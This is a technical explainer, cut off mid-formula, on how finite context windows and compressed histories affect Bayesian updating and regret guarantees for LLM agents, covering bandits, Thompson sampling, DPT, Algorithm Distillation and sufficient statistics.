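# Finite context windows and compressed histories in LLM agents: what they do to Bayesian updating and regret guarantees

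## Posteriors, regret and what an LLM agent has in its context

An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model (LLM) and carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command, reading a file or recommending a product. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so anything the agent learns during a task can reach the model only through the text of its next input. When an agent gets better at a task by using the record of its own actions and their results in that text, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

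Several theorems bound how much reward an LLM agent loses while it learns. Their proofs assume that the model updates on the whole interaction history (every action, observation and reward) as Bayesian statistics prescribes. Agents on long tasks violate this assumption because a language model accepts a limited amount of text per call. When the history exceeds that limit, the agent drops part of it, summarises it or selects pieces of it. It is then unclear how far the guarantees still hold and what the agent should keep.

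### The bandit problem and the posterior

The standard simple model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn about a lever only by pulling it. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and each gives 0 otherwise. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities chooses one option at each of T steps, where T is the horizon, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. It has to use some steps to find out which option is better, and each step on B earns less on average than a step on A. The problem is much simpler than debugging a program, but it isolates the learning part, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses it as a minimal "unit test" for exploration by language models.

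A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown facts before any evidence comes in. Here the unknown facts are the two payout probabilities; write θ for either of them. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for a given value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two,

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(results given θ),

and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The posterior is the distribution over θ given the evidence, and exact Bayesian updating means holding the posterior that this rule gives from the prior and the whole history.

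When rewards are 0 or 1, a convenient prior is Beta(1,1), which makes every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the update rule, in which a success adds 1 to the first parameter of the chosen option's Beta distribution and a failure adds 1 to the second. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β). If the agent pulls A four times and gets success, failure, success, success, its posterior for A moves from Beta(1,1) through Beta(2,1), Beta(2,2) and Beta(3,2) to Beta(4,2), with a mean of 0.67. Two pulls of B, one failure and one success, give Beta(2,2), with a mean of 0.5.

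The order of the results does not affect the posterior. The likelihood of the four pulls of A is θ × (1−θ) × θ × θ = θ³(1−θ), and any other arrangement of three successes and one failure gives the same product. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves more generally that permuting the rounds of a bandit history leaves the posterior unchanged. It also proves that an agent can use its current posterior as the next prior and discard the earlier history without losing information about the payouts. In the two-option problem, four numbers (pulls and successes for each option) can therefore replace a record of any length.

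The number of pulls matters as much as the success rate. Beta(4,2) and Beta(400,200) have the same mean, 0.67, but their standard deviations are about 0.18 and 0.02. An agent that writes down only "A succeeds about two thirds of the time" cannot tell the two apart.

### Greedy choice and Thompson sampling

An agent with a posterior still needs a rule for choosing its next action. The greedy rule picks the option with the highest posterior mean, which after the six pulls above is A, the better option. Greedy choice is often right, but it goes wrong when the better option does badly early on. Suppose the agent pulls A first and it fails, as it does three times in ten. A's mean drops to 1/3 while B's is still 1/2, so the agent switches to B and stays there as long as B's mean does not fall below 1/3. B pays half the time, so its mean settles near 0.5, and a random-walk calculation puts the chance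 that it ever falls below 1/3 at about 38 per cent. In the other 62 per cent of cases, the agent plays the worse option for ever and gets no new evidence about A to correct its estimate.

A general defect of greedy choice is that it may never select the best option again after its first samples, and the probability of this does not shrink as the horizon grows. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses greedy choice as a baseline that is known to fail in this way.

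Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, changes one step of the procedure. The agent draws one value of θ at random from each option's posterior and picks the option with the larger draw. With Beta(4,2) for A and Beta(2,2) for B, the agent picks B with probability 2/7, or about 29 per cent, which is also the posterior probability that B is the better option. After 700 successes in 1,000 pulls of A and 50 in 100 pulls of B, the chance of picking B is well under one in a thousand. Exploration declines as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

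Russo and colleagues give an example of how Thompson sampling uses the width of a posterior. One option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of five. The two weaker options have almost the same estimate. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it almost never tries the well-tested poor option but still explores the one the agent knows little about. A greedy agent would pick the first option every time.

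### Regret and its growth

Regret measures the price of not knowing. Write μ(a) for the payout probability of option a and M for the highest payout probability on offer. After T steps the regret is

R(T) = M·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

the expected reward of always playing the best option minus the expected reward of the options the agent did play. In the running example each choice of A adds nothing and each choice of B adds 0.2, whatever the coin flips bring. An agent that chose B 50 times in 1,000 steps has a regret of 10.

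Theorists care mostly about how regret grows with the horizon. The table shows three growth rates, omitting constant factors in the first two. The last column is the regret of an agent that picks between A and B by tossing a fair coin.

| Steps (T) | Logarithmic: ln T | Square root: √T | Linear: 0.1·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

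If regret grows logarithmically, the agent almost stops making mistakes, and each tenfold increase in the task's length adds the same small amount of regret. If regret grows with the square root of the task's length, the total keeps climbing, but the loss per step still falls towards zero. If regret grows linearly, the loss per step never goes away, and after some early point the agent stops improving on average. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, interpret measured regret curves this way by fitting each one with a logarithmic term plus a linear term, β·T. A β above zero indicates that the agent keeps falling short of the best option.

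Both of the slower rates are attainable. For a fixed pair of options, good algorithms reach regret of order log T divided by the gap between the options, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a matching lower bound. The √T rate applies when the gap can take any value. Telling two options apart takes on the order of 1/gap² pulls, which is 25 (times a constant) for a gap of 0.2 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.02. If the gap is around 1/√T, no algorithm can reliably find the better option in T steps, and the regret is of order √T. An agent therefore needs more history when smaller differences matter.

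Thompson sampling dates from 1933, but *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) was the first paper to prove that its regret is logarithmic. For two options whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the bound after T steps is of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. At Δ = 0.2 those terms are 5 ln T and 125, up to constant factors, so the fixed term is larger at any horizon an LLM agent is likely to reach. Such a bound describes how regret grows over very long runs, but it is a poor forecast of the loss in a run of a few hundred steps.

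Bayesian regret is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. A bound that holds for every problem also bounds the Bayesian regret, but the converse fails because an agent can do well on average and badly on a problem to which the prior gives little weight. For Thompson sampling with K options, the Bayesian regret is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the option the agent picks has the same probability distribution as the best option. This requires the agent to sample from the exact posterior. The rest of the proof relies on confidence intervals that narrow as pulls accumulate in the history, and an agent that sees only a recent stretch of its record does not have such intervals.

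### The loop of an LLM agent

In a bandit experiment with a language model, the history is text. One prompt used by Nie and colleagues casts the model as a fashion assistant for an online shop, names five garments, lists six earlier recommendations with a reward of 0 or 1 after each, and asks which item to recommend next. The program then adds the answer and its reward to the list and calls the model again, so the list grows by one line per step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried a summary that gives the number of pulls and the average reward for each option, and it stays at one line per option however long the run. For an exact Bayesian with independent priors on the options, the list and the summary give the same posterior.

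Coding and research agents work the same way, but their contexts hold more text. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share. The agent starts with standing instructions and a description of its tools, adds the user's message, and sends all of this to the model. It then appends the model's response, executes any tool calls in it, appends the results, and sends the longer record back. The cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call. The model therefore conditions each choice on a different text, which depends on the path the agent has taken so far. *OLIVIA* (2026) includes this dependence in its formal description of such agents.

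The context window, the largest input that a model can read in one call, limits this growth. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, has a window of 1,000,000 tokens. A bandit record would take tens of thousands of pulls to fill it, while an agent that reads files and test logs at 5,000 tokens a step would fill it in 200 steps.

At that point the agent has to cut its record, summarise it or select from it. Most deployed coding agents use compaction, in which the model itself summarises the history once the input nears the limit, and the summary replaces the history. The full transcript usually stays on disk, but later calls leave it out because of the cost. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, a session has 800,000 tokens of history, and drawing a fresh 100,000-token summary from the full record for a single query would cost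 $13 and take about 26 minutes. So agents carry the summary forward, and the next compaction works on a text that already contains the last one.

### Three ways to lose the evidence

An LLM agent can fail to condition on its full history because the history has been truncated or compressed, or because the model makes poor use of a long context that contains all of it.

Truncation drops part of the history, usually the oldest. Suppose that only the last ten pulls fit, and all ten were of A. The posterior for B computed from that text is Beta(1,1) again, however often the agent tried B before. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also points out that the posterior from a subset of the rounds can depend on the rule by which the agent chose its actions. Suppose an agent pulls A first and pulls A again only if the first pull paid, and its record now holds only the second pull, "A, paid". Updating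 on that record alone gives Beta(2,1) for A. But the second pull shows that the first also paid, so the correct posterior is Beta(3,1). Retrieval-based memory, in which the agent stores past episodes and copies a few into each input, omits text by a different rule and can lead to the same error.

Compression replaces the history with a shorter text, and the damage depends on what that text contains. "A: 3 of 4, B: 1 of 2" keeps everything that matters for the payouts, whereas "A looks better, at roughly 0.67" is a point-estimate summary, which keeps the best guess but loses the amount of evidence behind it. In open-ended work, nobody can list in advance the few numbers that will matter, and the agent has to commit to its summary before it knows what the next steps will require. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

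A model can use a long input poorly even when nothing has been deleted from it. Its reasoning gets worse as the input grows, an effect known as context rot, so the length it can use well is often much shorter than the length it can accept. For example, a list of 5,000 pulls may fit in the window, but the model's predictions may still be some way from those that a count of the successes would give. A larger window reduces truncation but does not solve this problem. Context rot also gives agents a reason to compact their history early, which lowers the risk of misreading the evidence but raises the risk of losing it.

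There are four main views of what an agent should carry forward. The first is to keep the full history in the input and rely on the model to condition on it, as in the Bayesian regret bound of *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), which assumes a mechanism for posterior sampling. The second is to replace the history with a sufficient statistic, a summary that gives the same posterior as the full data, such as the counts for A and B. The third is to have the agent write out its posterior in words or numbers, revise it after each round of evidence and act on a sample from it. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) builds such an agent by having language models carry out the steps of a known posterior-sampling algorithm. The fourth is to train the model to write whatever summary leads to the most reward, even if it doesn't preserve the exact posterior.

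## Context-length assumptions in proofs about transformers trained to learn in context

The regret bound in *Reason for Future, Act for Now* relies on the assumption that a general-purpose LLM updates as a Bayesian. In other work, researchers train a transformer on records of decision problems and prove that, if it fits those records closely enough, it acts like a known learning algorithm. Bayesian behaviour then follows from the training objective, but only for inputs of the kind and length that the training covered.

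### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. To make one training example, they draw a task at random, generate a dataset of interactions with it, pick a situation (a "state") and label it with the best action for that task. They can compute the label because they know the task, while the transformer receives only the dataset and the state. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the labelled action after every prefix of the dataset, so it covers anything from very little evidence up to n interactions. At test time the weights stay fixed and the dataset starts empty. The agent samples an action from the model's output, adds the result to the dataset and repeats.

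The trained model explores, although exploration is not an explicit part of this training procedure. In the two-option example, the record shows three successes in four pulls of A and one in two pulls of B. If payout probabilities are drawn uniformly, B is the better option in 2/7 of the tasks that produce this record. The training label is therefore B in 2/7 of those cases, and the prediction with the lowest average loss gives B a probability of 2/7. An agent that samples its action from this prediction is doing Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained model as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, drawing one task from it and following the best policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) for that task.

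Lee and colleagues prove that DPT produces exactly the same distribution of behaviour as posterior sampling, under several conditions. The model must match the pretraining distribution exactly for every input, which in practice would take unlimited data and a large enough network. The prior is the distribution of pretraining tasks, so it gives no weight to tasks absent from pretraining. In tasks with several steps per episode (one attempt from start to finish), the model must also see the states and actions of the current episode. Without them, it would in effect draw a new hypothesis at every step, whereas posterior sampling draws one and keeps it for the whole episode. Lee and colleagues left this extra input out of their experiments and call the simpler version an approximation.

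The proof also requires compliance, which means that each action in a pretraining dataset may depend on earlier entries but not on hidden knowledge of the task. If an expert who knew the answer had chosen the actions, many pulls of A would be evidence for A regardless of the rewards. Truncation causes a related problem because the remaining actions depend on results that have been removed. A DPT trained on complete records would misinterpret the lone entry "A, paid" from the earlier truncation example, and the proof does not correct for this.

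For tasks with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the equivalence gives a Bayesian regret of order H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), up to logarithmic factors. If the test tasks come from a different distribution than the pretraining tasks, the bound is multiplied by C, the largest ratio between a task's probabilities under the two distributions. Each pretraining dataset in this result holds K·H transitions, as many as the whole run, and in each episode the model conditions on all earlier episodes.

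The experiments met the length condition in only some settings. On bandits with five options, Lee and colleagues pretrained on datasets of up to 500 pulls and tested for 500 steps, and DPT's regret matched that of Thompson sampling. In Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid with a hidden goal, the context held 100 steps, the length of one episode, but the online test ran for 40 episodes, so the context could not hold the full record. DPT still found the goals faster than the competing methods, probably because Dark Room needs little memory, since one recorded visit to the goal reveals where it is. An agent comparing two noisy payout rates can't learn which is higher from a single observation.

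### A regret bound for a fixed horizon

DPT's equivalence theorem assumes a perfect fit. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) dropped that assumption in *Transformers as Decision Makers* and asked how large the network must be and how much data it needs. In their framework, an algorithm generates the training records and an expert labels each step with an action. They show that a transformer trained by maximum likelihood learns to imitate the expert's average choice given the record so far. If the expert always names the truly best action, that average is Thompson sampling, as in DPT.

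One of their experts is LinUCB, an algorithm for linear bandits, in which each option has d known features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. LinUCB estimates the weights by regression, adds a bonus to options whose reward is still uncertain, and picks the highest total. The regret bound for a transformer that imitates it has two parts:

regret ≤ order of d·√T·log T + order of T²·√(log(N·T/δ)/n).

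The first part is LinUCB's own regret. The second is the regret added by imperfect imitation. Here n is the number of pretraining records, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and N measures how many distinguishable algorithms the network class can express. The factor T² appears because the transformer can deviate from the expert at any of T steps and, in the proof, each deviation can affect the reward of the whole run.

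The bound requires the network class to contain a transformer that behaves almost exactly like LinUCB at every step up to T. Lin and colleagues construct one whose layers solve the regression by accelerated gradient descent. It needs on the order of √T layers, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction for Thompson sampling also has about √T layers, and its width grows with T^(1/4), partly because drawing from the posterior requires the square root of a matrix. For UCB-VI, a relative of LinUCB for tasks with finitely many states, 2H + 8 layers are enough for any number of episodes K, but the hidden width grows with K². All three constructions require choosing the horizon before building the network.

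The data requirement grows much faster. For LinUCB, log N is at most of order T^3.5 if the numbers of features and options stay fixed. About T^6.5 pretraining records, again ignoring logarithms, are then enough to keep the imitation term at order √T, so doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by about 90. At T = 200 the formula gives roughly 10^15 records. Lin and colleagues used 100,000 in their experiment at that horizon, and an eight-layer transformer came close to LinUCB's regret. Far fewer records than the bound requires can therefore be enough, and the bound is of little use for predicting how much data a longer run would need.

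When the expert did not generate the records, the imitation term is also multiplied by √R, where R measures how far the expert's choices differ from those in the data. With five options, randomly chosen actions and an expert that always makes one definite choice, R grows by a factor of 5 at each step and reaches 5^T after T steps. In an experiment on five-option bandits, transformers trained only on random play still imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 steps, which is better than the theory predicts, but then performed worse than Thompson sampling. A likely reason is that random play samples all five options about equally, so the model saw few training records like those from late in a Thompson sampling run, which consist mostly of pulls of one option.

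### Steps beyond the pretraining horizon

The theorems of Lin and colleagues cover only the first T steps. Their constructions match the expert only for t ≤ T, the pretraining records end at T, and the regret bound covers T steps. The input also encodes the time step, so a record of T + 1 steps contains a value absent from training. The DPT theorem is similarly limited to datasets of length at most n, because it equates the model with the pretraining distribution, which contains no longer datasets.

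How a trained transformer behaves after that point has to be tested empirically, and the little evidence there is looks unfavourable. Lin and colleagues mention that their transformers generalised poorly to a larger T and to shifted reward distributions in early experiments, but they give no figures. Lee and colleagues found DPT robust to changes in the reward noise, and even to 0-or-1 rewards after training on continuous ones. They ran those tests within the pretraining length of 500 steps, so DPT could still fail on longer records.

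Dropping the oldest steps keeps the input within the trained length, but the model then no longer conditions on the whole history, so the proof does not apply. If the context is instead cleared every T steps, the theorem applies to each block separately. Each block's regret bound is of order √T at best, and these bounds add up, so the bound for the whole run grows linearly with the number of blocks. Pretraining again for a longer horizon preserves the guarantee but requires the larger network and additional data described above.

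### Algorithm Distillation and contexts that span episodes

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Michael Laskin and colleagues ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks until it had mastered each one, and recorded its learning histories. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history up to that point. These labels come from a learner that improves over time, whereas DPT's labels are always the best action.

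Laskin and colleagues require a context long enough to show improvement in the training data. The source algorithm's policy changes little within an episode, so a model whose context covered only part of one could predict the next action well by copying the current level of skill, without learning how to improve. Over many episodes the policy visibly improves, and to predict a later action the model has to infer how earlier results changed the behaviour. In Dark Room, for instance, the agent might wander without finding the goal in an early episode and walk straight to it in a much later one, so the context has to include evidence from both.

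Long contexts require much more computation, though, because the computation in a transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the input length. Laskin and colleagues trained on stretches of c steps, fewer than the T steps of the full history. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, say this growth is why the original experiments were limited to simple environments with short horizons, and they replaced the transformer with a model whose computation grows linearly. Lee and colleagues reduced computation in another way when they compared Algorithm Distillation with DPT. They kept the context to one episode and trained the model to predict actions from many episodes later. Of the gaps they tried (10, 50 and 100 episodes), 100 worked best in Dark Room.

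The theorem of Lin and colleagues for Algorithm Distillation requires the full history as context, because the source algorithm receives every earlier step. A model that receives only the last c steps can at best learn the source algorithm's average action over all longer histories that could end in those steps. That average can be a good policy, but it may not have the same regret as the source algorithm.

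### The smallest context for temporal-difference learning

All of these results show that a full history is enough. In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of it is necessary for a narrower task, in which the policy is fixed and the model only has to estimate how good each state is.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes such estimates by correcting them repeatedly. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay. In the version that Zhao and colleagues study, each round sets a state's estimate to the average reward received there plus γ times the average current estimate of the states that followed. Information about rewards therefore travels back one step per round.

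An agent moves around a ring of four rooms, always from room 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving room 1 or room 3 and nothing for leaving the others, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Starting from zero, the estimates for the four rooms are (1, 0, 1, 0) after one round, (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) after two and (1.25, 0.5, 1.25, 0.5) after three. Every change from one round to the next is a multiple of either (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1), so these two patterns are enough to rebuild all the estimates, however many laps the record contains. The Krylov dimension, k_L, is the number of independent patterns in the first L rounds of changes. Here it is 2 from the second round on. If only leaving room 1 earned a reward, the reward would reach one new room per round and the dimension would rise to 4, the number of rooms.

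Zhao and colleagues prove that k_L is the smallest number of context tokens (here, vectors) that reproduces the first L rounds exactly, if one fixed linear map turns the tokens back into estimates. The lower bound holds because m tokens can generate at most m linearly independent patterns. For the upper bound, they construct a transformer that reduces N recorded transitions to average rewards and transition frequencies for the n states, and then to k_L tokens. Each pattern has an entry for every state, so the memory is of order n × k_L, independent of N. They also show that no encoder that responds continuously to the data can improve on this order.

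With fewer than k_L tokens, some error is unavoidable. The best achievable worst-case error with m tokens is of order γ^m × max{1, 1/(m(1−γ))}. At γ = 0.99, going from 10 tokens to 20 only about halves this error, and the fast exponential decline starts at around 100 tokens. The error on particular tasks can follow a very different pattern. In one set of cyclic tasks with a Krylov dimension of 12, the average error was 0.86 with 11 tokens and zero, up to rounding, with 12. In another set with a dimension of 24, the error was already down to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 12 tokens.

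The paper's main saving comes from a task of this kind. The task's exact dimension is as large as possible, but a few patterns account for nearly everything, and a context accurate to 0.01 is 88.7 per cent smaller than a compact table of the statistics that TD needs. On a gridworld where each state leads to only a few others, that table is already small, so the saving disappears.

The encoder also has to read all N transitions while it builds the small context. In a task with 480 states, the finished context takes 49 KiB, but encoding needs about 10,800 KiB at its peak, so the construction does not help an agent whose record is already too long for its input. With up to eight tokens, transformers that had to learn the compression themselves did better than a hand-built scheme that stores the estimates from selected rounds, with errors of 0.50 to 0.89 against 1.00 to 1.72. But their error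 stopped falling after a few tokens and was still at least 0.5 with 24 tokens, while the hand-built contexts reached errors of 0.10 and 0.03.

For regret, the main limitation is that the agent in this theorem makes no choices. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to control. One obstacle is that the compressed context depends on average rewards and transition frequencies but not on how often the agent visited each state, so ten laps of the ring give the same tokens as ten thousand. The context therefore preserves the point estimates but not the amount of evidence behind them, which Thompson sampling needs in order to decide how much to explore.

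### Assumptions of each theorem

| Result | Assumed context | Horizon | Permitted compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT as posterior sampling (Lee and colleagues) | All earlier episodes, plus the current episode's states and actions | K episodes of H steps; pretraining datasets of K·H transitions | None |
| Imitation of LinUCB (Lin and colleagues) | All earlier steps | Up to T, fixed before pretraining | None |
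| Imitation of Thompson sampling (Lin and colleagues) | All earlier steps | Up to T, fixed before pretraining | None |
| Imitation of UCB-VI (Lin and colleagues) | All earlier steps and episodes | T = K·H, fixed before pretraining | None |
| Exact TD estimates (Zhao and colleagues) | k_L tokens, built from all N transitions | L rounds of estimation under a fixed policy; no regret bound | Down to k_L tokens |
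| Approximate TD estimates (Zhao and colleagues) | m tokens, built from all N transitions | Any number of rounds under a fixed policy; no regret bound | Any m, with worst-case error of order γ^m × max{1, 1/(m(1−γ))} |

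## A sufficient statistic can replace the history

A Bayesian agent uses its posterior to pick its next action, so it needs the history only to compute that posterior. If a short summary gives the same posterior as the full history, the agent can delete the history without changing how it acts. For example, Thompson sampling has the same regret at every horizon whether it uses the counts for options A and B or the complete list of pulls. It is harder to determine how often such a summary exists and how short it can be.

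*The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two requirements for an agent's memory. The memory must preserve all the information about the world that the observations contain, and the agent must be able to update it using only the newest observation, because the older ones are gone. The posterior meets both requirements. It is also a minimal sufficient statistic, so an agent can compute it from any other sufficient statistic and cannot compress it further without losing information about the world.

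### The factorisation criterion

A summary φ(x) of data x is sufficient for an unknown θ if, given φ(x), the probability of the full data does not depend on θ. For example, given that three of A's four pulls paid, every order of the results is equally likely, whatever A's payout probability is.

The usual test is the factorisation criterion. A summary is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors,

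p(x | θ) = h(x) · g(φ(x), θ),

where h does not involve θ and g depends on the data only through φ(x). Since h(x) is the same for every θ, the rescaling in Bayes' rule removes it, and the posterior depends on φ(x) alone for any prior.

An agent's history also includes the agent's own actions. The likelihood of the history has two factors per step: the probability of choosing the action given the earlier record, and the probability of the reward given the action and θ. If the agent chose the action using only its earlier record, the first factor does not contain θ and is part of h. An agent that summarises its complete record can therefore ignore the rule by which it explored, but an agent with a truncated record cannot, as the lone entry "A, paid" showed earlier.

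### Summaries of fixed size

When rewards are 0 or 1, the likelihood for an option with success probability θ is θ^s·(1−θ)^(n−s), where n is the number of pulls and s is the number of successes. It depends on the history only through n and s, so these two counts are sufficient. An agent with K options can therefore store 2K numbers, and the number of digits in them grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls.

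In a linear bandit the options share features, so the agent can learn about one option by trying another. Write x for an option's features and θ for the d unknown weights, so that the expected reward is x′θ, and suppose the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ². Let the features of the chosen options be the rows of a matrix X and the rewards the entries of a vector y. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

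−(y′y − 2θ′X′y + θ′X′Xθ) / (2σ²).

The terms that involve the weights θ depend on the data only through X′X and X′y, and the term y′y goes into h. After each step the agent adds xx′ to X′X and x times the reward to X′y, then discards the step. X′X is symmetric, so it has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries. With d = 20 the summary holds 210 + 20 = 230 numbers however many steps the agent takes, whereas the raw record holds 21 million after a million steps. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm that Nie and colleagues describe for such problems keeps a feature matrix for each option, with one row per pull. Its exploration bonus depends on each matrix X only through X′X, so the agent does not need to keep the rows.

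In a task with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, the likelihood is a product of those probabilities, each raised to the number of times the transition occurred. The transition counts, a summary of the rewards and the agent's current state therefore form a sufficient statistic. For S states and A actions, a table of the counts has S²·A entries, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 squares with four moves. Most entries stay at zero, but the table takes less space than the full history only after the agent has repeated the same moves many times. Unlike the compressed context of Zhao and colleagues, the table shows how much evidence the agent has.

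The environment's state may also be hidden. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes with the agent's actions, and the agent receives only noisy observations of it. The sufficient statistic is the belief state, the posterior distribution over the current hidden state. Suppose a server is either healthy or faulty. Between checks, a healthy server becomes faulty with probability 0.1 and a faulty one recovers with probability 0.2. A check passes with probability 0.9 if the server is healthy and 0.3 if it is faulty. If the agent gives "healthy" a probability of 0.80 after one check, the possibility of a change before the next check lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the next check passes, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.90. All earlier checks affect this result only through the 0.80.

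The agent must know these probabilities to update its belief. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe this as a main limitation of belief states, because an agent that is still learning its environment doesn't know them. It can treat the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state, but the belief then covers both the original hidden state and the probabilities, and usually has no compact form.

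### Models without a fixed-size summary

The reward models above work out so neatly because they belong to the exponential family, the distributions of the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(η(θ)·u(x) − A(θ)).

When an agent multiplies the likelihoods of n independent observations, the exponents add, so the sum of the u(x) values is a sufficient statistic whose length is the same for every n. In the 1930s Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois independently showed that, under certain conditions, only distributions in the exponential family have a sufficient statistic whose number of components stays bounded as the sample grows. The observations must be independent real numbers from the same smooth distribution, the set of possible values must not depend on θ, and the statistic must be continuous.

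The theorem applies only when the set of possible values does not depend on the unknown parameter. If rewards are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, that set changes with θ, and the largest reward so far and the number of observations are sufficient even though the distribution is outside the exponential family. The theorem also requires the statistic to be continuous, because an agent could otherwise store the whole sample as a single number by interleaving the digits of its observations. When observations are independent and take only finitely many values, the count of each value is always sufficient.

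Outside the exponential family, an agent generally has to keep the whole sample. For example, the Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, has density proportional to 1/(1 + (x−θ)²) when its centre is θ. The likelihood of a sample is then proportional to one over the product of the terms 1 + (x−θ)² for each observation x. This product is a polynomial in θ with complex roots x ± √−1 for each observation, so the likelihood function determines every observation, though not their order. Any sufficient statistic determines the likelihood function up to a constant factor, so it must contain the entire sorted sample.

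Changes over time can also make a short summary insufficient. Suppose A's payout probability may have changed once, at an unknown step. To compare the possible change points, the agent needs the number of successes before each one, which amounts to the full sequence of results. "700 of 1,000" is a sufficient statistic only if the payout probability stayed constant.

### Hypotheses that come after the compression

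If the agent considers only a finite list of hypotheses, a short summary exists for any kind of distribution. The agent stores one log-likelihood per hypothesis and, after each step, adds the log-probability of the new result under that hypothesis. Together with the prior, these totals give the exact posterior. They do not help evaluate a hypothesis that was missing from the list.

For example, a coding agent runs an unreliable test 20 times and sees five failures. Under its first hypothesis, each run fails independently with probability 1/4, and under its second with probability 1/2. The log-likelihoods are −11.2 and −13.9, so the data favour the first by about 14 to 1. The agent writes the two log-likelihoods into its summary and drops the list of runs. Later it reads a configuration file and thinks of a third hypothesis, that a scheduled job breaks every fourth run.

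In the deleted list, the failures came at runs 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. This pattern has probability 1 under the third hypothesis and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ under the first, so the full record would have favoured the third over the first by about 77,000 to 1. The agent cannot compute that ratio from the two log-likelihoods, even if the summary also included "5 of 20", because the ratio depends on the order of the results.

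A defender of this view could reply that the agent should include every hypothesis from the start. In the comments under *The Bayesian Agent*, its author grants that a belief could in principle cover all of physics, but adds that a larger belief space makes learning harder. Another commenter objects that the argument does not establish when the information compresses to a sensible size. This objection is serious in open-ended text tasks. An agent that debugs a program or reviews literature forms most of its hypotheses in natural language as it works, and nobody can list them beforehand. Any two different sequences of results have different probabilities under some hypothesis, so only the complete record is sufficient for every hypothesis that might come up.

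Many of those hypotheses are far-fetched, and an agent can reasonably accept some loss. It can also keep the transcript on disk, as most coding agents do, and reread it when it thinks of a new explanation. Without the transcript, the agent in the example would have to run the test again. When the agent keeps the transcript, the summary saves reading time on most steps but doesn't replace the history. A third commenter suggests that human memory works somewhat like this: old memories become harder to reach, but people can still re-examine them when they need to make a major update.

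### Approximate information states

To act well, an agent needs to predict the rewards that its actions will bring, which does not always require the exact posterior over everything unknown. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory of compression on this idea. It defines an information state as a compressed history z that, together with the next action, predicts both the expected reward and the next value of z as well as the full history does. The paper proves that the best policy based on an information state earns as much as the best policy based on the full history.

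An information state can be much smaller than a posterior over the whole environment. If a television in the room shows random noise that does not affect the rewards or anything else that matters, the agent does not need to remember the picture, although it then cannot predict its next observation in full. For a machine that wears out between inspections, the agent needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then.

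In some problems, even a point estimate is an information state. If a known linear system has Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the agent needs only its best estimate of the hidden state. The uncertainty around that estimate follows a fixed schedule, whatever the agent observes or does, so the agent cannot learn more by exploring. In a bandit, the uncertainty depends on which options the agent has tried, so the estimates alone are not enough.

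For an approximate information state, the two properties need to hold only up to stated errors. At step t, the expected reward computed from z may differ from the true one by at most ε_t. The predicted distribution of the next z may differ from the true one by at most δ_t in some chosen distance. Both limits have to hold for every possible history and action. Subramanian and colleagues prove that an agent that plans as if its compressed model were exact loses at most

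2·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) + 2·(ρ₂δ₁ + … + ρ_Tδ_{T−1})

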